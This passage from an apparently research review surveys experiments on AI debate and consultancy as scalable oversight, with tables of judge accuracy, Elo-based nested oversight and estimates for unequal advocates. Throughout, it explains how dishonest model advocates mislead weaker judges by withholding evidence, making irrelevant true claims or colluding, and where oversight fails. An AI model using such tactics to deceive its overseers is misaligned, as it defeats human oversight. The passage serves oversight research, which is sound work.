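The comparison was imperfect because the team started collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't introduce consultancy until June, and the mix of participants changed in between. They ran partial checks for this, but the main difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04).

### More persuasive models

Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with language models as advocates and both people and models as judges. Each debate lasted three rounds. The strongest advocate was GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts of every speech to choose from. The researchers selected the 21 human judges from 30 paid annotators because they agreed with one another and explained their decisions well. Selecting them by accuracy would have required the right answers, which an overseer wouldn't have.

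| Advocates and judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | Judge with the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | close to 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| GPT-4, judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | close to 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, judged by people (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, judged by GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

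In the last row, debate closed about 60% of the gap between a judge who knew nothing about the story and one who had read it. Human judges were just as accurate when they only read a finished debate as when they questioned the advocates. AI judges were less accurate when a model questioned the advocates during the debate.

GPT-4 had shown no such benefit from debate a year earlier. Khan and colleagues used a newer model, put much more work into its prompts, and chose among drafts. Choosing among drafts may not have been essential, since debate still helped the judge in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a small replication without any optimisation for persuasiveness.

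#### Measuring persuasiveness

The researchers wanted to know what would happen as advocates got better at winning. They measured persuasiveness by how often the judge chose an advocate's answer, averaging over both sides of each question so that nobody benefited from having the easier answer. This doesn't require knowing which answers are right. They built 20 debaters from four language models by varying the number of drafts and revisions, then ran a tournament and converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

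1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time.

Khan and colleagues then used the right answers to give each debater two ratings, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive when defending right answers, and this advantage was larger for debaters who were more persuasive overall. In a debate between two copies of the same model, the advantage determines the judge's accuracy. By the rating formula, 76% accuracy corresponds to a lead of about 200 points for the side defending the right answer. Accuracy rose with persuasiveness because ratings for defending right answers increased more than ratings for defending wrong ones.

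In consultancy, the judge's accuracy fell, because better drafts made the lone advocate more persuasive mainly when it was wrong. Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings had already made the models good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same models had the same training when they debated. The difference is probably that in a debate, the opponent can quote the damaging passage that a skilled consultant leaves out.

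The human judges' errors fit this account. In 74% of wrong verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest advocate. In 67% of wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. As advocates get better at selecting evidence, the first kind of error will become more common and the second rarer.

But the underlying language model affected the advocates' ratings more than anything else did. Stronger debaters also gave longer quotations and invented fewer of them, so part of the rise in accuracy reflects better use of evidence. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a judge gains when advocates improve only their rhetoric.

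The models were also reluctant to lie, and sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which revealed the right one to the judge. Khan and colleagues reduced these concessions by choosing wrong answers that the story made plausible, but they say it is unclear whether debate would work with models that are willing to deceive.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, found a similar trend. They kept the model fixed and evolved its debating instructions over 20 generations, discarding the less persuasive half each time. In one run with a small model, instructions that won more debates also led to more accurate judging, with a correlation of 0.89. That run had only ten test questions. The correlation also included instructions that the researchers had deliberately kept bad, so it may partly reflect the difference between competent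 and incompetent debaters. In another run, deceptive strategies overtook rational ones in the last two generations, so a longer contest might have turned out differently. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, researchers trained the debating models themselves on the same kind of question.

### How much depends on verified quotations

In all of these debates about hidden stories, the judge could at least trust the quotations. When the debaters are AIs, software has to check the quotations. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, had the debater mark its quotations so that a program could search for them in the text. Khan and colleagues' program labels a quotation as verified if the same words appear in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. Their instructions told the judge to trust only verified quotations,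 but the AI judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

Khan and colleagues compared three versions of both debate and consultancy, in which advocates could use only arguments, only quotations, or both. GPT-4-Turbo was both advocate and judge. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone. A liar could then invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge could not check it. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments made it less accurate, because free text helped the liar more than it helped the honest side.

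Parrish and colleagues had seen a hint of the same pattern in people, who did slightly better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. In the later experiment, 81% of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

The opponent may therefore contribute mainly by choosing what the judge sees. This fits the economists' result for rivals who have opposed interests and can both prove what they know.

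*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) tested debate without verified evidence. The advocates could see an image, while the judge had only their claims about it. Debates were run only on questions where two models disagreed. The judge was right 58.6% to 60.5% of the time in debates, depending on the model, and 46.5% to 59.9% of the time in consultancies. For the best of the four models, debate improved the judge's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points over consultancy. But each model argued for the answer it had actually given, so none was defending an answer it knew to be false. The experiment shows that a judge can sometimes settle honest disagreements without checking the evidence, which is easier than detecting deliberate deception.

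Stories suit verified quotation unusually well because all the facts are in one text of about 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words), and a program can check any quote against it. Khan and colleagues point out that a stronger model may know things without having a source to quote. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the judge in these experiments as artificially limited, and notes that Kenton and colleagues found no significant benefit from debate over asking the judge directly when the advocates had no extra information.

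### Letting the judge check a few facts

Quotations chosen by the advocates may help the judge, but a small experiment from 2026 suggests that letting the judge check some claims can backfire. The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy compared with its rival's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, read the description and debated each question three times, giving 318 debates.

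The judge saw only the debate. It was either another copy of the same model or a much smaller one with 8 billion parameters. Before deciding, it could ask a fact-checker whether the description supported a particular statement. The fact-checker was another copy of the large model and could see the description. It was supposed to answer "yes" if the description supported the statement, "no" if the description contradicted it, and "not addressed" otherwise. The table shows the percentage of debates that the dishonest side won.

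| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates only) | 0.0% | not tested |

For the larger judge, two questions raised the number of successful lies from about 6 to about 30 out of 318. The experimenter read the debates that the judges got right without questions but wrong with them, and found two main causes.

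For the 70B judge, the more common one was a misleading answer from the fact-checker, which occurred in about 60% of these cases. One judge asked whether the text said that a penalty of 200 units of iron had been paid "without dispute". The text said that the debtor had paid but didn't mention whether anyone had disputed it. The fact-checker answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed", and the judge then concluded that the honest debater had said something false.

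The 8B judge more often asked about a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest side, doing so in about 80% of its cases. In the blockade debate, for example, a liar might mention that the rival still controlled the mountain passes. Even if true, this doesn't show which economy came out ahead, but a weak judge may take the fact-checker's confirmation as a sign that the whole argument is sound.

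Verified quotations are less prone to either problem. A program that matches words can't misinterpret a question, and the advocates, who know the text, decide what to verify. In this experiment the judge had to choose what to check without knowing which facts mattered. The checks also came after the debate, so the honest debater could not explain that "without dispute" was a detail or that the passes were irrelevant. Letting the debaters respond to the fact-checker's answers might work much better.

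The experimenter blames the misleading answers more on this fact-checker than on debate, and a better fact-checker might remove them. The other problem may be harder to fix, because it lies in the judge's reasoning. More checking did seem to help eventually, since the 70B judge made no mistakes with 20 questions. But with only 39 debates, its true error rate could still be as high as about 7%, which isn't clearly different from the result with five questions.

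It is also unclear why the 70B judge was right 98% of the time without questions, when it had no verified evidence, since Khan and colleagues had found that judges do badly without such evidence. The judge may have been able to guess, because in the published example the right answer is full of specific figures and the wrong one has none. The experimenter didn't test how often the judge could pick the right answer before hearing any debate. The debaters may also have been poor liars, as GPT-4 was in 2023. If so, checking facts could do little to improve the judge's accuracy and could reduce it a lot, and the same few questions might be more useful against a liar who could invent convincing figures.

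## Experiments where the advocates reason better than the judge

When the judge sees everything the advocates see, the advocates can help only by pointing out something the judge overlooked or could not have worked out alone. Experiments of this kind test the effect of a difference in skill rather than a difference in information.

### One pair of advocates, four judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with simpler protocols on nine sets of questions, using 128 questions from each. In three sets, the advocates had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, the judge saw the same material as the advocates. Five of these six were text only and covered university-level exam questions, popular misconceptions, graduate-level science, formal logic and arithmetic word problems. The sixth used images. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, argued both sides.

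On the text-only sets, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. But a judge that sees the whole problem can also just answer it, and by that standard the results were mixed:

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.10) |
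| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the advocates) | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate. Even when the advocates had an article to quote from, Gemma was no more accurate after a debate than when it answered without the article. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, was judging copies of itself, so there was no skill gap. Of the two judges of intermediate strength, only one improved. That improvement would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing four judges, so this is weak evidence that debate helps at all when there is a skill gap.

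Developers train and test models mostly on answering questions directly, so the researchers suspect that the judges did worse because weighing two opposed cases was unfamiliar. Asking the judges to reason step by step before the verdict made them no more accurate and sometimes less, perhaps because weak judges relied on their own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the transcript. Longer debates didn't help either. Stronger advocates raised judge accuracy on the questions with hidden articles, but the trend was much less clear on the other questions.

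Kenton and colleagues also studied advocates that choose their own side. From their existing transcripts, they selected those in which an advocate defended the answer that the same model gave when it answered the question directly. In open consultancy, judges agreed with the advocate about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, where an opponent had to argue the other side, judges were slightly less accurate than in consultancy when the advocate had chosen correctly and far more accurate when it hadn't. On the text-only sets, overall accuracy was about equal between the two.

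Two equally accurate judges can accept wrong answers at very different rates. Suppose an advocate picks the right answer 80% of the time. A judge that accepts 90% of the advocate's answers, whether right or wrong, is correct 74% of the time. A judge that accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones is also correct 74% of the time. If the verdicts are used as rewards in training, the first judge rewards 90% of the advocate's wrong answers, while the second rewards 50%.

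### A critic that is free to agree

In that version of open debate, the opponent had to attack the first advocate's answer even when it was correct. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues dropped this requirement. In their setup, one model, the proposer, writes a solution, and a critic says whether it agrees. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

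The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems, graded with hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge could score well on accuracy by accepting everything. The researchers therefore measured macro-F1, which gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. For each of the two classes, one calculates

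F1 = 2 × (solutions the judge correctly put in the class) / (solutions the judge put in it + solutions that belong in it)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right:

| Judge | Accuracy | F1, right solutions | F1, wrong solutions | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 70% | 0.82 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Accepts 55 right and 15 wrong solutions | 70% | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
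| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The first two judges are equally accurate, but only the second can tell right from wrong.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of stronger advocates with a weaker judge. Debate helped in three of them:

| Task | Advocates (share of problems solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Gain over consultancy, in macro-F1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
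| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0, or 7.3 with simpler instructions |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate improved on consultancy mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, these mistakes fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all verdicts, and the judge did not become more likely to reject correct solutions.

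The first line of the table gives two figures because the original instructions put consultancy at a disadvantage. They told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own check, and the smaller Qwen judge often responded by inventing bugs in correct programs. Removing those instructions raised its score in consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77 but barely changed its score in debate, so about half of debate's original 14-point gain over consultancy came from the flawed instructions. The researchers did not repeat this comparison on the grid puzzles.

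### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust.

To test the first part, they compared the critic's decisions to agree or disagree with the verdicts of a judge that saw only the solution. In the three pairings that improved, the critic was clearly better than this judge, and a judge that also saw the critic's output scored within three points of the critic's macro-F1. The critic was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points better in the small Qwen pairing, so neither critic could help the judge much.

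In one programming problem, the judge checked the critic's claim for itself. The task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose branch sizes add up to a target. The proposer's program rejected targets smaller than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. On its own, the judge ran the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it independently, tried a tree of three nodes and found that the program accepted an impossible target.

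In another problem, the critic warned that the program would fail when the input was 0. The gpt-oss judge accepted the program with 99% confidence, wrongly claiming that it had a special case for 0.

The researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own:

| Judge | Checked, in consultancy | Checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|
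| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

The last two judges checked less after a critic had spoken, as if relying on the critic to check for them. No human verified these labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large to be sampling error.

Elasky and colleagues call their condition a hypothesis, and the experiment had only five pairings. Both parts of the condition held in the same three pairings and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary. The tasks differed too, with two of the three successes on grid puzzles and both failures on code. The two null results don't rule out gains of up to about 3 to 5 points.

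The judge scored as well after seeing only the solution and the critic's opening statement as it did after a full debate with rebuttals. In the pairings that improved, it gave the same verdict both ways 94% to 99% of the time. Replacing the critic with a second proposer who defended its own solution didn't help. The benefit in these experiments came from one independent check. The idealised protocols rely on a long exchange to narrow a dispute, but the judge didn't need one here. Rebuttals might still matter in training, which the experiment did not cover.

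### The extension to mathematics

In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added competition mathematics. These are the judges' macro-F1 scores:

| Advocates and judge | Solution only | Solution with the proposer's defence | Solution with one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
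| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy in the first two pairings, and Elasky and colleagues count both as successes, which makes five out of eight across all the tasks. But consultancy was the worst format for all three judges, because the proposer's defence persuaded them to accept wrong solutions. The gpt-oss judge did slightly better with the bare solution than after a full debate, so the critic did no more than offset the harm from the defence. Only the larger Qwen judge did better after a full debate than with the bare solution.

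A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 might favour debate. In the invented example above, the judge that tosses a coin outscores the judge that accepts everything, though neither knows anything. Consultancy makes judges more accepting, so debate could score higher just by making them less accepting. The researchers replied that this could account for about one of the 14 points on code. Plain accuracy also rose in all five successful cases, by between 2.5 and 10.9 percentage points.

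The commenter also objected that the format is closer to a grader with an assistant, because a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary. This limits what the results can show. The proposers defended solutions they had reached themselves, so the judges were catching honest mistakes. A model that knew its solution was wrong might hide the flaw better.

The June post also casts doubt on how independent the judges were. The larger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it got right, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was largely rubber-stamping the critic's opinion, though problems that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too. The same judge had shown its own checking in 98% of the correct verdicts sampled from code debates, so a judge can evidently go through the steps of checking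 and still follow the critic.

### People and models judging the same debates

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues had people and AI models judge the same debates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about science and technology. One pair, for example, concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after each debate.

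No document was hidden from the judges, but the advocates knew the subject from their training and most of the human judges did not. The judges also could not check quotations or facts. So for the human judges, this was partly an information gap without verifiable statements, which in theory is the hardest case for a judge.

Debate nevertheless raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (92 people, *p* = .028). Among the 80 people who instead questioned a single advocate (consultancy), accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, yet their confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Confidence among those who read debates rose from 58 to 68.

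The results for AI judges were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95% after debates (*p* = .068), and it also fell in consultancy. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40% (*p* = .044). Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Three small open models all scored lower after debates, but only Gemma 3 4B's fall, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant.

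Comparing accuracy before and after a debate does not fully allow for these different starting points. The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each topic, whereas most of the models already knew most of the answers. Someone who starts at 41% can gain nine points by guessing, and a judge that starts at 85% has far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. It helps to ask instead how often judges changed their minds, which one can work out from the published percentages:

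| Judge and protocol | Of those who began right, switched to wrong | Of those who began wrong, switched to right |
|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 44% | 41% |
| People, debate | 11% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 1% | 43% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 6% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 10% | 18% |

Debate moved people towards the truth more often than away from it, whereas a lone advocate moved them about equally in both directions. This is better evidence for debate than people's final accuracy of 57.6%, which is not clearly above chance for 92 people. Debate also moved GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 towards the truth more often than away from it, although the evidence for Claude rests on only 28 wrong starting answers. Both models still lost accuracy overall because they had so few errors to correct. If people had started at 85% and switched at the rates in the table, they would also have lost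 about four points. The comparison isn't exact, since the questions that a well-informed judge gets wrong are probably harder. But it suggests that much of the contrast in the paper's title, between humans who correct their judgments and weaker models that don't, comes from the difference in their starting accuracy.

Carro and colleagues tried to equalize the models' starting points by instructing some to hold a false belief about the topic. Starting accuracy then fell to between 50% and 54%. Debate raised accuracy by about 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 for GPT-4o, and left it roughly unchanged for the other three commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to become more accurate when its assigned belief was true and less accurate when it was false. Because the models were told both to keep to the assigned view and to revise it for good reasons, some may have been following instructions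 rather than judging the arguments.

The experiment has other limits. The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and the commercial judges was narrow. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. The questions required knowledge of facts rather than long chains of reasoning, so the human results provide little evidence about whether people could follow an argument too complicated for them to construct.

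### Juries

Several unreliable judges might do better than one. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time is right 65% of the time, and a majority of seven is right 71% of the time. But if each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. When each is right 40% of the time, a majority of seven is right 29% of the time.

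Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate but never met. The majority's answer was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident judges were given more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant, but most of the improvement probably came from the debate, because individuals in a separate experiment reached 63.0% before talking to anyone. After discussion, their accuracy was about the same, at 62.2%, but their confidence had risen again.

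Weighting by confidence makes sense for people. Across two of the experiments, human judges were right 61% of the time after a debate, but 74% of the time when they reported confidence of 75 or higher. The AI judges' confidence mostly followed the belief the researchers had assigned them, whether or not it was true.

Voting did not significantly improve accuracy when the judges were three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 assigned a mixture of true and false beliefs. When the copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, because those in the minority gave way even when they were right. Seven copies did no better than three, as one would expect of judges that share the same errors.

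Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models, but lowered it slightly in panels of seven copies of the same model. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the gain may not have come from mixing models.

### How able the judge has to be

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe debate as an amplifier. A good judge can follow arguments it could not have invented and can set aside a bias once somebody points it out. A judge that welcomes whatever confirms its prejudices will reward advocates for appealing to them. This suggests a threshold of ability above which debate improves on the judge and below which it makes things worse. They call this an intuition and say it could fail if the region between success and failure is very wide, or if the threshold differs so much between questions that even strong judges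 often fall short.

One of their own informal debates shows that a judge can fail without being gullible. Two experts argued about a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and so sided with the liar. The honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge who saw the transcript identified the honest side.

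In the later experiments, replacing a judge with a better one both raises the judge's ability and narrows the gap between judge and advocates, and these two changes have different effects. The results can therefore look like evidence for a middle range, in which the judge is weaker than the advocates but not too weak. Carro and colleagues read their results, and those of Kenton and colleagues, this way, though they note that they did not vary the gap directly.

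Elasky and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of the critic's ability from that of the gap between critic and judge. They kept the finished code transcripts by Qwen3.5-122B but replaced the smaller Qwen judge with Qwen3.5-122B itself. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the judge's score in consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81 while its score after debates stayed about the same, at 0.84. So once a judge is good enough to use the critic, the critic's ability determines the score after debate, and the gap determines only how much debate improves on consultancy.

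A wide capability gap between the advocates and the judge does not help a judge that cannot use the critic at all. Gemma 3 4B was much further behind its advocates than GPT-5.2 was, and it lost the most accuracy of any judge in the study by Carro and colleagues.

A judge's ability to solve the problem is a poor guide to where this minimum lies. Gemini 3 Flash solved one in eight grid puzzles and gained 14 points from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained nothing. Knowledge of the subject is also a poor guide, since the people in the October study knew less than any of the models and debate still corrected many of them. The judge needs to be able to test an argument against the problem and decide based on the argument's content.

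An overseer can partly check whether a judge is following the arguments, without knowing the right answers, by showing it the same debate with the speeches in the opposite order. When Carro and colleagues did this, Gemma 3 4B chose the true statement 67.7% of the time when the advocate for that statement spoke first and 27.3% when that advocate spoke second. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Such a judge is influenced more by the order of the speeches than by their arguments, and better advocates would not fix that.

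## How results change as the gap grows or the advocates are unequal

Most debate experiments test only one or two gaps between the advocates and the judge, and nearly all use equally capable advocates. Khan and colleagues list three kinds of debate: the debaters are stronger models than the judge, they have seen a text that the judge has not, or all three parties are equal. None of these has unequal debaters. Reedi and colleagues define judge accuracy as accuracy in debates between identical copies. But the gap between advocates and judge will widen as models improve, and training may not keep the advocates equally capable.

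### Elo ratings and the judge's side of the gap

The Elo ratings that Khan and colleagues used to compare debaters can also express the gap between a judge and the advocates. The same formula predicts that the weaker of two players will win 24% of the time at a gap of 200 points, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800. The rating is a logarithmic measure of strength, as *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to everyone's rating doesn't change them.

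*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) uses these ratings to study how oversight changes with the gap. In its debate game, the overseer is a judge who wins by picking the right answer, and the opponent is a model that argues both sides. Each of thirteen models received one rating as a judge and another as a debater. The paper compares both with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies.

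They expect skill at a game to depend on general ability *g* in three stages:

- below a threshold *g*₁, the game rating stays at a low level *E*₁, because the model is too weak to play
- between *g*₁ and *g*₂, it rises in a straight line, *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁)
- above *g*₂, it stays at a high level *E*₂, because there is nothing left to gain

The slope *α* is the number of game points that one point of general ability buys.

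On questions about common misconceptions, the judges' ratings rose with general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern on two other sets of questions, and mostly flat ratings for both roles on a fourth. They call the result promising because it suggests that a good judge can stay effective against very persuasive debaters.

The line could be flat even if stronger models are better at lying, because the same model argues both sides and any gain in persuasiveness helps the true answer as well as the false one. A debater's rating in this game measures only how often the judge is wrong.

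### Chains of overseers

A chain of judges might be able to oversee a much stronger model when a single judge cannot. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues calculate the chain's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities for each step. A smaller capability gap makes each step more likely to succeed, but covering the same total gap then takes more steps, any of which can fail.

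In an invented game, the overseer has a 400-point lead over an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to either role. The target is 800 points above the first overseer.

| Steps | General gap at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
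| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are best here. Without the 400-point lead, a single step would succeed 1% of the time, and extra steps would lower that rate. Engels and colleagues prove that extra steps also lower the success rate without such a lead in any game of this kind where equally able players have equal chances of winning.

They estimate that, for debate, the best chain succeeds 51.7% of the time when the target is 400 points above the first judge, and less often for stronger targets. A judge who tossed a coin in a single debate would be right 50% of the time, so by this estimate debate is barely better than guessing at that gap.

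The researchers find that the best number of steps in debate grows with the gap, so their fitted line for debaters presumably rises a little. If stronger debaters were no harder to judge, a chain would be pointless, because the first judge would do as well against the strongest model as against the next one up.

The calculation also assumes that a debater is safe to trust once the judge reaches a correct verdict. But one correct verdict is little evidence about whether the debater would judge the next model honestly. Multiplying the probabilities further assumes that the steps are independent. If all the models in the chain share a blind spot, one deception could work at every step.

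### Extending the curve to larger gaps

The general ratings in this experiment ran from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap that Engels and colleagues tested was 274 points. The 400-point estimate is already an extrapolation beyond that range.

The ratings are also imprecise. Each set had 20 questions, and a judge that gets 14 of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 48% to 85%. That interval spans about 320 Elo points, more than the whole range of general ability in the study. Combining results from many opponents reduces the uncertainty only partly, because every opponent debated the same 20 questions.

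The biggest problem is that the nested estimates assume neither judges nor debaters reach a plateau. But in the researchers' own model, the curve is flat at low ability before it rises. The debaters' flat line could mean that all the models of early 2025 were below the threshold at which general ability starts to help a model exploit a judge. If so, the data cannot show where that threshold is. The researchers did find both plateaus in a simple counting game, where they could observe the whole curve.

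They also prompted the models to deceive instead of training them to, and assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other rather than collude. The fitted lines are useful for comparing judges within the tested range, but not for predicting results at gaps of many hundreds of points.

### A stronger advocate against a weaker one

We can use Khan and colleagues' results to estimate roughly what happens when the advocates are unequal. With matched advocates, their AI judge was right 76% of the time, which corresponds to an advantage of about 200 Elo points for the side defending the truth. The estimate assumes that this advantage stays the same when one advocate is stronger, and that the stronger advocate's lead adds to it when that advocate defends the truth and subtracts from it when it defends the falsehood.

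| Stronger advocate's lead | It wins when arguing for the truth | It wins when arguing for the falsehood | Judge accuracy over both assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 24% | 76% |
| 200 | 91% | 50% | 70% |
| 400 | 97% | 76% | 60% |
| 800 | 99.7% | 97% | 51% |

The stronger advocate always does better when it argues the true side, but this gain shrinks from 52 percentage points to 3 as its lead grows. With a lead of 800 points, it has little incentive to argue the true side. These figures are illustrative, because the real head start from arguing the true side varies with the debaters and the questions.

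Kovařík and Carey expect stronger debaters to win even from positions that favour their opponents, as strong players do in Go. They add that a losing player may complicate the game on purpose to make the result more random. They suggest studying such mismatches by running the same debating program on both sides with different amounts of computing power.

### Knowledge, search and rhetoric

A stronger liar may know more, be better at finding arguments, or present them more persuasively. An honest opponent's chances of overcoming the liar's advantage depend on which of these kinds it is.

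An honest advocate's advantage depends on how much they know. In the earlier example of two economists, the politician publishes a random ranking of all possible sets of four cases. The honest economist had 32 supporting cases against the liar's 8 and won 99.8% of the time. But economists can submit only the cases they know. If the liar knows all 8 of theirs and the honest economist knows 12 of the 32, the honest economist can form 495 sets against the liar's 70 and wins 88% of the time. The honest economist wins half the time if they know 8 cases, and only 18% of the time if they know 6.

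Heckett and Conitzer prove a general version of this. Let *r* be the number of submissions available to the side that should win, divided by the number available to the other side. If neither side can see the other's options, the lowest error rate that any rule can guarantee in general shrinks in proportion to 1/*r*, so making *r* ten times larger cuts the error to about a tenth. If both sides' options are common knowledge, the error can fall faster than any power of 1/*r*.

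An honest advocate can often offset a gap in knowledge if the organisers give it the same sources as the liar. One decisive fact is enough if the honest advocate can prove it, even if the liar knows more. The liar's extra knowledge is most dangerous when only the liar has learned the decisive fact.

*Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) formally models debaters that know different things. Young represents each debater's knowledge as a subspace, the many-dimensional equivalent of a plane, and derives an exact formula for debate's advantage from the angles between the two subspaces. When the debaters have identical training data, debate reduces to a method that needs only one model.

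This partly conflicts with the usual advice to match the advocates by using two copies of the same model. Copies are equally strong but have the same gaps in their knowledge, so neither can supply a fact the other lacks. Two different models could correct more of each other's mistakes, but one might argue much better than the other. Copies can still help a judge in the way the disclosure theory describes, since each has a reason to reveal what the other would hide.

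Kovařík and Carey's version of feature debate for independent pieces of evidence shows the effect of a better search. Each fact multiplies the judge's odds for the side it supports by a fixed factor, so each advocate should present its strongest facts. Suppose each advocate may present five facts, and the true side has five strong ones, which multiply the odds by 4, and many weak ones, which multiply them by 2. The false side has two strong facts and many weak ones.

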